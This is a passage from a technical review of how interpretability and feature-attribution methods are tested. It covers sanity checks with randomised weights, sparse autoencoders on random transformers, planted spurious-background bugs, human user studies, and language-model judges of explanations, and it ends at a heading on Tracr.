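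Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS in 2024. It covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, and their inventors present these as reasons to trust them. The theorems concern someone using the attributions to decide between two claims about a model, such as whether a small increase in a feature raises the output. If the model could be any function in a rich enough class, such as neural networks, the person may do no better than random guessing. Similar limits apply to finding spurious features and to advising a rejected applicant on what to change.

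These are worst-case results. If a model is linear and the baseline is zero, a positive attribution for a positive feature does mean that raising the feature raises the output. But the user needs an independent reason to believe the model is that simple. Neither the attribution nor a perfect score in XAI-Units, where the expected answer is usually a difference from a baseline, provides one.

Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend deciding exactly what question to answer and then running the model to answer it. For the three functions, one extra evaluation at $x = 2.1$ is enough. The outputs are 1 for $f$, 1.05 for $g$ and 0.9 for $h$.

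## The weight randomisation test: explaining a network after its learning is erased

A test can expose some wrong explanations of a large photograph classifier's outputs, even though nobody knows the right explanation for most of them. If a developer erases everything a network has learned and the explanation of its output hardly changes, the explanation can't depend much on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is an attribution displayed as a picture, with the important pixels highlighted.

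### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces trained weights with random ones. Adebayo's team randomised the layer nearest the output and recomputed the map. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They used Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

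At each stage, they compared the new map with the original. One measure was the rank correlation between the two orderings of the pixels, which is 1 for identical orderings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They computed it once with signed attributions and once with absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counted for or against the class. Another measure, the structural similarity index, roughly approximates a person's judgement of whether two pictures look alike.

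The second test shuffles the training labels. A network can still reach over 95% accuracy on its training pictures, but only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they reveal nothing about how pictures relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stayed the same when the network was trained on those random diagnoses, it could not have explained the correct diagnosis.

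### Which maps stayed the same

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps barely changed however many layers the team randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps did change visibly but still gave positive importance to most of the digit.

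For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after the team randomised several blocks of Inception v3, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a critical review, also notes that some metrics detected changes that were hard to see in the maps.

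The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Suppose a picture has six black pixels with value 0 and four white ones with value 1. Gradient times input gives every black pixel zero, whatever the gradient is. If we draw two unrelated random gradients, the absolute values of the two maps have an average rank correlation of 0.92, and 0.85 in the worst case. If the gradients are equally likely to be positive or negative and we keep the signs, the average correlation is 0. Someone who looks only at the outline would therefore miss a change that is visible in the signs.

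A network's architecture can also produce outlines. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over a picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an area of uniform brightness, the nine nearby values of $a$ are all 1 or all 0, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge they differ, and the gradient changes. Even a random filter therefore draws the edges of objects.

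### The 2020 replication and a proof

Faulty code can reset a network's weights, and a developer might hope explanations would reveal the fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) simulated this fault by randomising the weights of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, from the top layer down. They tested more methods than in 2018, including several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides a class's output score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels.

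The maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when the weights in the upper layers were randomised. The same was true of deconvolution, a closely related method, and of several relevance-propagation variants, including Deep Taylor decomposition and PatternAttribution.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, had already proved why some of these methods fail. Many of them use a rule that passes back only positive contributions. If neuron $i$ has relevance $r_i$, then neuron $j$ in the layer below receives

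$$r_j = \sum_i \frac{\max(0,\, w_{ij}h_j)}{\sum_k \max(0,\, w_{ik}h_k)}\; r_i$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight connecting it to neuron $i$. Each step back multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list.

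Suppose, for example, that each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two-thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one-third to the other. To explain "cat" we start with $(1,0)$, and to explain "dog" with $(0,1)$. One layer down, the relevances are $(0.67, 0.33)$ and $(0.33, 0.67)$. After five layers they are $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$, so the two explanations are nearly identical. Randomising the top layer changes only the starting relevances, so it barely changes the explanation five layers down.

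Real networks behave similarly. Sixt's team used this rule on VGG-16 to explain the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them added up to 0.000371. This is a more serious problem for the method than the randomisation result, because the map can't show why an ordinary trained network scored one animal higher than the other.

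DeepLIFT was the only method of this family that passed. Its rule lets negative relevance in one layer affect positive relevance in the next. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's maps converged too, as their theory predicted. Their proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each step and so isn't a chain of matrix products. For PatternAttribution, Sixt and colleagues had to rely partly on measurements. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reaches similar results from milder assumptions and also accounts for guided backpropagation.

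### Disputes over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a method can fail the test because of the pictures used. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit, as the trained network does. Correct maps for both networks would then highlight the digit. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the centre.

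To avoid this, they designed tasks in which the network has to ignore something conspicuous. In one, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group, which it did with about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a network with random weights, but only the espresso for the trained network. In another task, they added shapes to pictures of digits, and the maps highlighted whichever of the two the network had been trained to name.

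These results refute the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores a network's weights. However, they consist of a few example pictures, and they are compatible with the finding that the method ignores the upper layers. Yona and Greenfeld chose tasks that would make the early layers of a trained network differ from random ones, so a method that used only those layers could show the difference. Yang and Kim's BAM benchmark, which doesn't use random networks, also provides evidence against guided backpropagation. When it compared trained networks on the same pictures, the method barely responded to how important the pasted dog was.

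Alexander Binder and colleagues raised two more problems in 2023. First, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the information from the lower ones in place. Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 1, and we draw the weights above them from a standard normal distribution. The first channel still makes the larger contribution to the next neuron about 94% of the time. A correct explanation of the partly random network should therefore partly resemble the original explanation, and a method whose explanation changes completely may be flawed.

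Their second objection is that the similarity scores favour noisy methods. A map of random noise, redrawn each time, has almost no similarity to the previous one, so it passes easily. The plain gradient's maps are also noisy. The 2025 paper on modified backpropagation also cites earlier work in which methods that were insensitive to weight changes did well in tests that covered parts of the image, so the two kinds of test can rank methods differently.

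In 2024, Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed two repaired versions of the test. One averages the maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the effect of noise. The other replaces similarity scores with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes after all the weights are randomised. Neither version changes the task or the pictures, so neither answers Yona and Greenfeld's objection.

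### What a pass or a failure proves

A failure is serious if a correct explanation would have had to change when the weights were randomised. The cat and the spaniel meet this condition because the map has to explain two different scores. A failure on handwritten digits alone is much weaker evidence, since the same pixels may matter to the random network. It also helps to know why a method fails, and Sixt's team give a reason for the rule that passes back positive contributions. People who want to debug a trained network should avoid methods that use that rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the sanity checks.

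A pass shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and then coloured the pixels at random would pass with excellent scores. Some researchers nevertheless treat a pass as evidence of correctness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) measures low similarity after randomisation and suggests that the highlighted regions are therefore what the model sees, which doesn't follow. Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests in 2018 as checks to run before using a method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests beyond classifiers to networks that locate objects in pictures.

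### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same control works for methods that examine a network's activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained weights. In another, they redrew the other weights but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens (words or parts of words). A third version was Pythia before training. They also included a control in which every token got a new random vector each time it appeared.

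They scored the SAEs with a common automated procedure. A language model reads passages in which an SAE feature is active and describes what they have in common. It then gets passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement.

On the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse on the smallest models, which may explain why an earlier study of one-layer transformers found that such scores separated trained from random networks.

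How can a random transformer have features that a language model can describe? It still gives every token its own vector, and its layers may preserve much of the difference between them. An SAE could then find a feature for the word "Tuesday", say, and the description would be easy to check. Heap and colleagues tested for such simple features by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

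$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy increased with depth, which would be expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not increase in this way.

The SAE may therefore be describing the random network correctly, much as a map of a digit can be correct for a random classifier. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the new one emphasises the metrics. The new emphasis seems better, because a high score shows that someone can describe a feature, but not that the model learned it in training.

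Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. The team froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder directions change during training, but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

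On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, one SAE with the milder restriction scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. Even with completely frozen directions, the best single feature for each concept identified it as accurately as in a trained SAE, and both SAEs scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of random features, a few will match any given concept by chance.

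Their claim that random baselines match trained SAEs needs some qualification, though. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves plenty of room for learning, because it allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A direction that begins at right angles to a useful feature can therefore end with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. The completely frozen versions did clearly worse on some measures. They explained 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a trained SAE. On a test of editing single facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing its language, frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62 and trained SAEs about 0.72 to 0.74. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. They suggest a new SAE design should have to beat these baselines by a wide margin.

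### Dead salmon and statistical tests

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, and some appeared significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this result with the plausible explanations that interpretability methods can produce for random networks. It argues that researchers should treat every explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives.

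The simplest test compares the trained network with many random ones. A researcher chooses a score $T$ for how well an explanation fits, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on $B$ random networks to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \text{ that are at least } T}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks scores as high as the trained one, the p-value is $1/21$, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

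The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a film review is positive. On BERT, an older language model, probes for this property beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But their results at each layer were statistically indistinguishable from results at the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain grammatical information, but much of it comes from the words themselves and remains when the weights are random.

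A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m and randomised the layers above them. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variance from the embeddings alone and about 38% from the last random layer. Probes on the trained layers did better, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. This comparison is narrower than the one with BERT, because it measures what the layers add to information already in the embeddings. Other controls include shuffling the labels, using partly trained networks and randomising a single block.

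This test suits claims about what a network has learned, but it is a poor test of whether an attribution is correct. The paper suggests scoring attributions by their correlation with the effects of actual interventions. If a method always gives each feature's exact effect in a linear model, the correlation is 1 for the trained model and for every random one. The p-value is then $(B+1)/(B+1) = 1$, the worst possible result, even though the method is perfect. For attributions, it makes more sense to keep the network fixed and compare the explanation with random explanations, as XAI-Bench does.

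Beating a random network also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Suppose a network has two copies of a part that performs some task, and either copy is enough. Two different circuits, each containing one of the copies, will reproduce the behaviour perfectly and beat random networks, and ablating either copy alone changes nothing. The paper describes this as a deeper problem than the false discoveries in random networks. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well and designing further interventions to tell them apart.

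## Planted bugs: spurious backgrounds, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

A developer can tell that a classifier's weights are random without an explanation, because its predictions are useless. A fault that leaves accuracy high is harder to notice, as when a bird classifier has learned to recognise the sky. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers and tested whether feature attributions revealed them.

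### Where a bug can enter

Training chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise a loss $L$ on the training inputs and labels, and prediction applies the resulting model to a new input:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}};\theta), \qquad \hat y = f_{\hat\theta}(x_{\text{test}})$$

Adebayo and colleagues sort bugs by where the defect lies. A data bug is a defect in $X_{\text{train}}$ or $Y_{\text{train}}$, such as a background that always matches the label, or a batch of wrong labels. A model bug is a defect in $\theta$, as when faulty code resets some weights or freezes a layer during training. A test-time bug is a defect in $x_{\text{test}}$, such as an input of a kind the model never saw in training, or one prepared differently from the training images. They acknowledge that this scheme may not fit bugs with several causes.

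They tested spurious backgrounds, wrong labels, re-initialised weights and unfamiliar inputs. The experiment with re-initialised weights was the weight randomisation test on VGG-16.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

The team trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, using about 10,000 photographs. It was 94% accurate on ordinary photographs. They then planted the bug by putting every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, and trained the network again. When shown these backgrounds with no animal in them, the new network predicted the associated animal 97% of the time.

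The network can therefore classify the pictures from the background alone, but it may also use the animals. Pictures in which the two conflict, such as a bird in a bamboo forest, would show which has more influence on its output.

The team then used 15 methods to compute attribution maps for pictures of an animal on a background, and compared the maps with two reference masks. The first mask is 1 on the background and 0 on the animal. The second is the first multiplied by the attribution map for the same background without an animal. Each score is the structural similarity between map and mask, averaged over 190 pictures.

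| Method | Background mask | Mask weighted by an attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second column of scores, which runs from 0.78 to 0.98 across all 15 methods, that the attributions identify the spurious background. But VarGrad has the best score against one mask and nearly the worst against the other. To see how that can happen, we need the formula for structural similarity, which compares two maps $a$ and $b$ in small windows and averages the results:

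$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, the constants are usually $c_1 = 0.0001$ and $c_2 = 0.0009$.

Suppose a method produces a few bright pixels and leaves the rest nearly black. In a window where its map has a uniform value of 0.001 and the mask is 1, the similarity is 0.002. If the map is instead compared with another map that has a uniform value of 0.002, the similarity is 0.99, even though the second map is twice as bright. Nearly black maps therefore get low similarity to a white mask and high similarity to any other nearly black map. This probably explains the scores of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since both involve squares, which shrink small values relative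 to the largest.

The weighted mask has a more basic flaw, because the standard the team use to judge attributions includes an attribution. An edge filter would do well even though it uses no model. Its map of an empty sky shows the edges of the clouds, and its map of the same sky with a bird adds only the bird's outline, so the two maps match everywhere else.

The plain background mask avoids this circularity, but it is correct only if the network ignores the animals completely. The team's only control was a map of random noise, which had a similarity of 0.000003 to the attributions. A more demanding control would be the map that a bug-free network produces for the same picture, and some of the same researchers added that comparison in 2022.

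### Wrong labels

For the second data bug, the team flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. The resulting network's accuracy was 93.2% on the training pictures and 88% on the test pictures. For individual mislabelled pictures, the team compared this network's attributions with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 across all methods, so a developer looking at the attribution map of a mislabelled picture would probably see nothing odd.

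Attributions are therefore a poor tool for finding wrong labels, but they may still be accurate. If training accuracy was measured against the flipped labels, the network may have reproduced as few as a third of them and classified the other mislabeled pictures correctly. For those pictures, a correct explanation should hardly change. Even if the network learned the wrong label, it may have used the same pixels. If $p$ is the probability of "bird", the probability of "dog" is $1-p$, so the two gradients differ only in sign. The team's gradient maps used absolute values, which removes that difference.

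Wrong labels are a fault in particular training examples, so methods that examine training examples seem better suited to finding them. Influence functions estimate how much the loss on one example would change if a given training example had more weight. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the training pictures by their influence on their own loss, because a network has to learn a mislabelled picture as an exception. Averaged over 50 mislabelled pictures, a developer would have had to check 11% of the training set to find the error, compared with about half in a random order. The team caution that this was only a first exploration.

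### Clothes shown to the wrong model

The test-time experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The team computed attributions for these pictures from a network trained on clothes and from networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. A digit classifier can only label a shirt as one of the ten digits, so its output is meaningless. The table compares the digit classifier's attribution maps with those from the clothes network.

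| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.41 | 0.034 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Many of the maps looked alike, although for most methods their pixel rankings were unrelated. VarGrad and guided backpropagation were exceptions, but not consistently. For example, guided backpropagation's rank correlation fell to 0.078 when the other network had been trained on birds and dogs.

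Someone who inspects these maps by eye could easily believe that the digit network was handling shirts sensibly. But the maps are not necessarily wrong, because Yona and Greenfeld's objection about pictures with a single object applies here too. The rank correlations are low, but this is little help in practice. To compute one, a developer needs a second network trained on the right kind of picture, and a developer who had that network would have no reason to use the wrong one.

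### Fifty-four quality testers

To find out how people use such maps, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. Each participant played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

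Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 for the three methods. They also rejected a model with a randomised top layer and an ordinary model that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases, their main reason was the model's wrong predictions, rather than the maps. The label bug was also much cruder here than in the earlier experiment, because the team randomised all the training labels instead of flipping a tenth.

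The model with spurious backgrounds had learned to associate each breed with a scene, such as beagles with canyons and Great Pyrenees with snow. The test photographs had matching scenes, so wrong predictions were unlikely to reveal the fault, which makes this model the best test of the maps. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants reported that the maps highlighted unexpected parts of the picture, yet some still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, the average rating was higher for the spurious model (3.05) than for the normal one (2.81).

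All the participants saw attributions, so we can't tell how they would have rated the spurious model from its predictions alone. The team also suggest that people may have relied on predictions because they could judge dog breeds for themselves. A tester who knew nothing about X-rays, for example, might pay more attention to the attributions.

### When the tester does not know the bug

In the 2020 experiments, the researchers knew that the background was the problem, so they knew what to look for in the maps. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture.

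They planted three signals in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. One was a tag, one a pattern of stripes and one a slight blur of the background. Each signal appeared in training only with one class $j$, such as hands of children before puberty. The team then measured how far the network $f$ depended on the signal. They took pictures without it that the network did not assign to class $j$, added the signal, and counted how often the answer changed to $j$:

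$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big[f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

They called a network spurious if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. This is a better check than testing on the empty skies and bamboo forests, because the signal has to override whatever else is in the picture.

When the researchers knew about the tag and gave the spurious network a tagged hand, the attributions highlighted the tag. The maps' similarity to a reference that marks only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. With the blur, the corresponding scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. But an appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

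To imitate the engineer's position, the team compared maps from the spurious and normal networks on pictures without the spurious signal. If the maps are alike, she can't use them to detect the bug. In the tag experiments, the similarity was between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the other three methods. The paper rates the second range as weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ between the two networks. The measure therefore gives less support than one might expect to the paper's conclusion that the bug stays hidden.

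The difference would not help the engineer much, though, because she has only one network and can't compare its maps with a normal network's. Two normal networks with different random starting weights might also produce different maps, and comparing them would show how much of the difference comes from the tag.

### False alarms on normal networks

An attribution might highlight a tag just because it is a bright, sharp object. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by giving tagged pictures to normal networks, which they had confirmed did not rely on the tag. The table shows how closely the maps from both kinds of network matched the reference that marks only the tag.

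| Method | Hands: spurious | Hands: normal | Knees: spurious | Knees: normal | Dogs: spurious | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

These figures measure similarity and don't count false alarms, but they undermine the good scores for known bugs. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps resembled the tag more closely than those of the network that relied on it. A user who knew about the tag and saw it highlighted could easily have blamed the wrong network.

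The team single out guided backpropagation as the method most prone to false alarms because it has the highest scores for normal networks. But it also has the highest scores for spurious networks, and the gap between the two is the largest of any method on knees and dogs and nearly the largest on hands. By this measure, it distinguished the networks at least as well as the other methods did, which is surprising because it barely responds to randomised upper layers.

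TCAV, which scores concepts chosen by the user, gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested them as concepts, but its scores for anatomical concepts such as the wrist did not help detect the bug. ACE, a related method, divides pictures into segments and tests those, so the user does not have to name a concept. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur. Influence functions ranked tagged training pictures highly when the test picture also had a tag, so, as with TCAV, they relied on the user's choice, in this case of a tagged test picture.

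### Warned and unwarned users

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a larger study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned some participants, but not others, that the model might rely on spurious signals. One group saw only the model's predictions, a comparison the 2020 study lacked. The table gives participants' median willingness to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5.

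| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the spurious model only when they had been warned what kind of fault to look for and had seen TCAV's scores. Attributions did not lead people to reject it, even with the warning.

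Still, the explanations may have been of some use to people who had no warning. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating for the spurious model from 4 to 3, while the normal model's stayed at 4, which suggests that they raised some doubt. The team reasonably counts this as a failure, because a rating of 3 means undecided and an undecided tester might let the model through. Influence functions lowered the ratings of both models equally, so they didn't help people tell the two apart.

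The paper recommends using attributions to confirm a suspicion, by choosing pictures that contain the suspected signal and explaining the output for the class that the signal favours. This advice applies only to visible signals. Given the scores for normal networks, it also seems sensible to run the same pictures through a network known to be free of the fault.

### Signs that people cannot see

The explanations might contain evidence of an unknown bug that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) began *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by criticising the similarity measures. On a simple task with drawn shapes, the three main measures could hardly distinguish random heatmaps from an ideal explanation. The random heatmaps scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996, and the ideal explanation scored 1.000, 0.991 and 0.990.

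Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity below 0.00023 for two random pictures. Both figures could be right, given the formula for structural similarity. If two unrelated noise maps have the same average and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their similarity is roughly $c_2/(2\sigma^2 + c_2)$, which is about 0.0004 when $\sigma$ is 1 and 0.95 when $\sigma$ is 0.005. A similarity score therefore means little unless we know how the researchers scaled the maps.

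Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a classifier that looks at an explanation and guesses whether the network behind it is spurious. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each planted signal, used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30. If the classifier were perfect, its average loss in bits would be

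$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the explanations of spurious networks and those of normal ones. This would put every type of explanation on one scale. Real classifiers fell short of perfection, so the team report accuracy instead, where 0.5 means guessing. Random heatmaps scored 0.512, which correctly shows that they contain no information.

Spurious networks are hardest to identify from pictures that have no planted signal and belong to a class that never had one. When the signal was a small square, the classifier identified spurious networks from the integrated gradients maps of such pictures 59% of the time for flat shapes and 100% of the time for three-dimensional ones. The researchers saw nothing in the maps of the three-dimensional shapes that would alert a person.

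This is good evidence that a bug can change explanations in places where nobody would look for it. But the classifier learned from 70 networks with the bug and 70 without it, an advantage the engineer with the knee X-rays didn't have. An engineer who could build such a collection would already know about the tag. The classifier may also have detected some other side effect of training on altered pictures, rather than reliance on the square.

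### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most explanation methods never face a test like the one with 200 participants. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian at MIT Lincoln Laboratory to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned human testing or feedback. The team read them, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested their explanations on people, or 0.7% of the total. (A news report, Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, gives the number as 126.)

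The true share is probably higher than 0.7%. The search matched "human" or "user" followed by words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would have counted as having no human test. The search also would not have matched "human subject study", the phrase used in the abstract of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations on people. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated explanations with users. That figure is probably closer to the truth for prominent work.

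Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report the number of participants, and some had only two or three experts. Others recruited students to judge tools meant for doctors or pilots. Many asked people whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad explanation. A study with a planted bug is better because it has a right answer. Participants should reject the spurious model and accept the normal one, whatever they think of the maps.

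### XAI-Arena: language models as judges

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so one alternative is to replace the participants with a language model. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and how much they would help someone act. GPT-5.4 played one of four roles: a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The explanations covered four types of model and came from five methods: SHAP, LIME, DiCE (which finds small changes to the input that would alter the output) and two methods that describe a model's overall behaviour.

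Clarity had the highest average rating, 5.70, and help with taking action had the lowest, 2.89. Ratings were generally lowest when GPT-5.4 played the end user. SHAP was rated highest for faithfulness, and DiCE for clarity and help with taking action. The researchers also collected ratings from 48 people, which had a rank correlation of 0.693 with GPT-5.4's. They think the model's ratings can guide the choice between methods, but they do not regard the model as a direct substitute for human judges.

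The faithfulness ratings deserve little trust because GPT-5.4 could not run the model to check the explanations. It received the explanation, the name of the method, the type of model, and some details of the task and prediction. It may have rated SHAP highly because SHAP has a good reputation. The human participants' agreement doesn't resolve this, since people who see only an explanation cannot check it against the model either.

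Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the faithfulness ratings of SHAP and LIME explanations with a removal metric. The rank correlation was −0.127, so explanations that did better on the metric tended to have slightly lower ratings. Removal metrics are themselves unreliable, so this does not prove the ratings wrong. The ratings had much higher rank correlations with measures of stability (0.66 to 0.75), but the researchers note that this may only be because SHAP was both more stable than LIME and rated more faithful. A planted error would test the judge more directly. For example, a researcher could swap the attributions of two features and see whether the faithfulness rating falls.

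## InterpBench and MIB: locating circuits in transformers

To test a method that finds circuits, researchers need a network whose working parts they already know. The hand-built networks in XAI-Units test only feature attribution, and most circuit research concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer.

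### One program, from code to circuit

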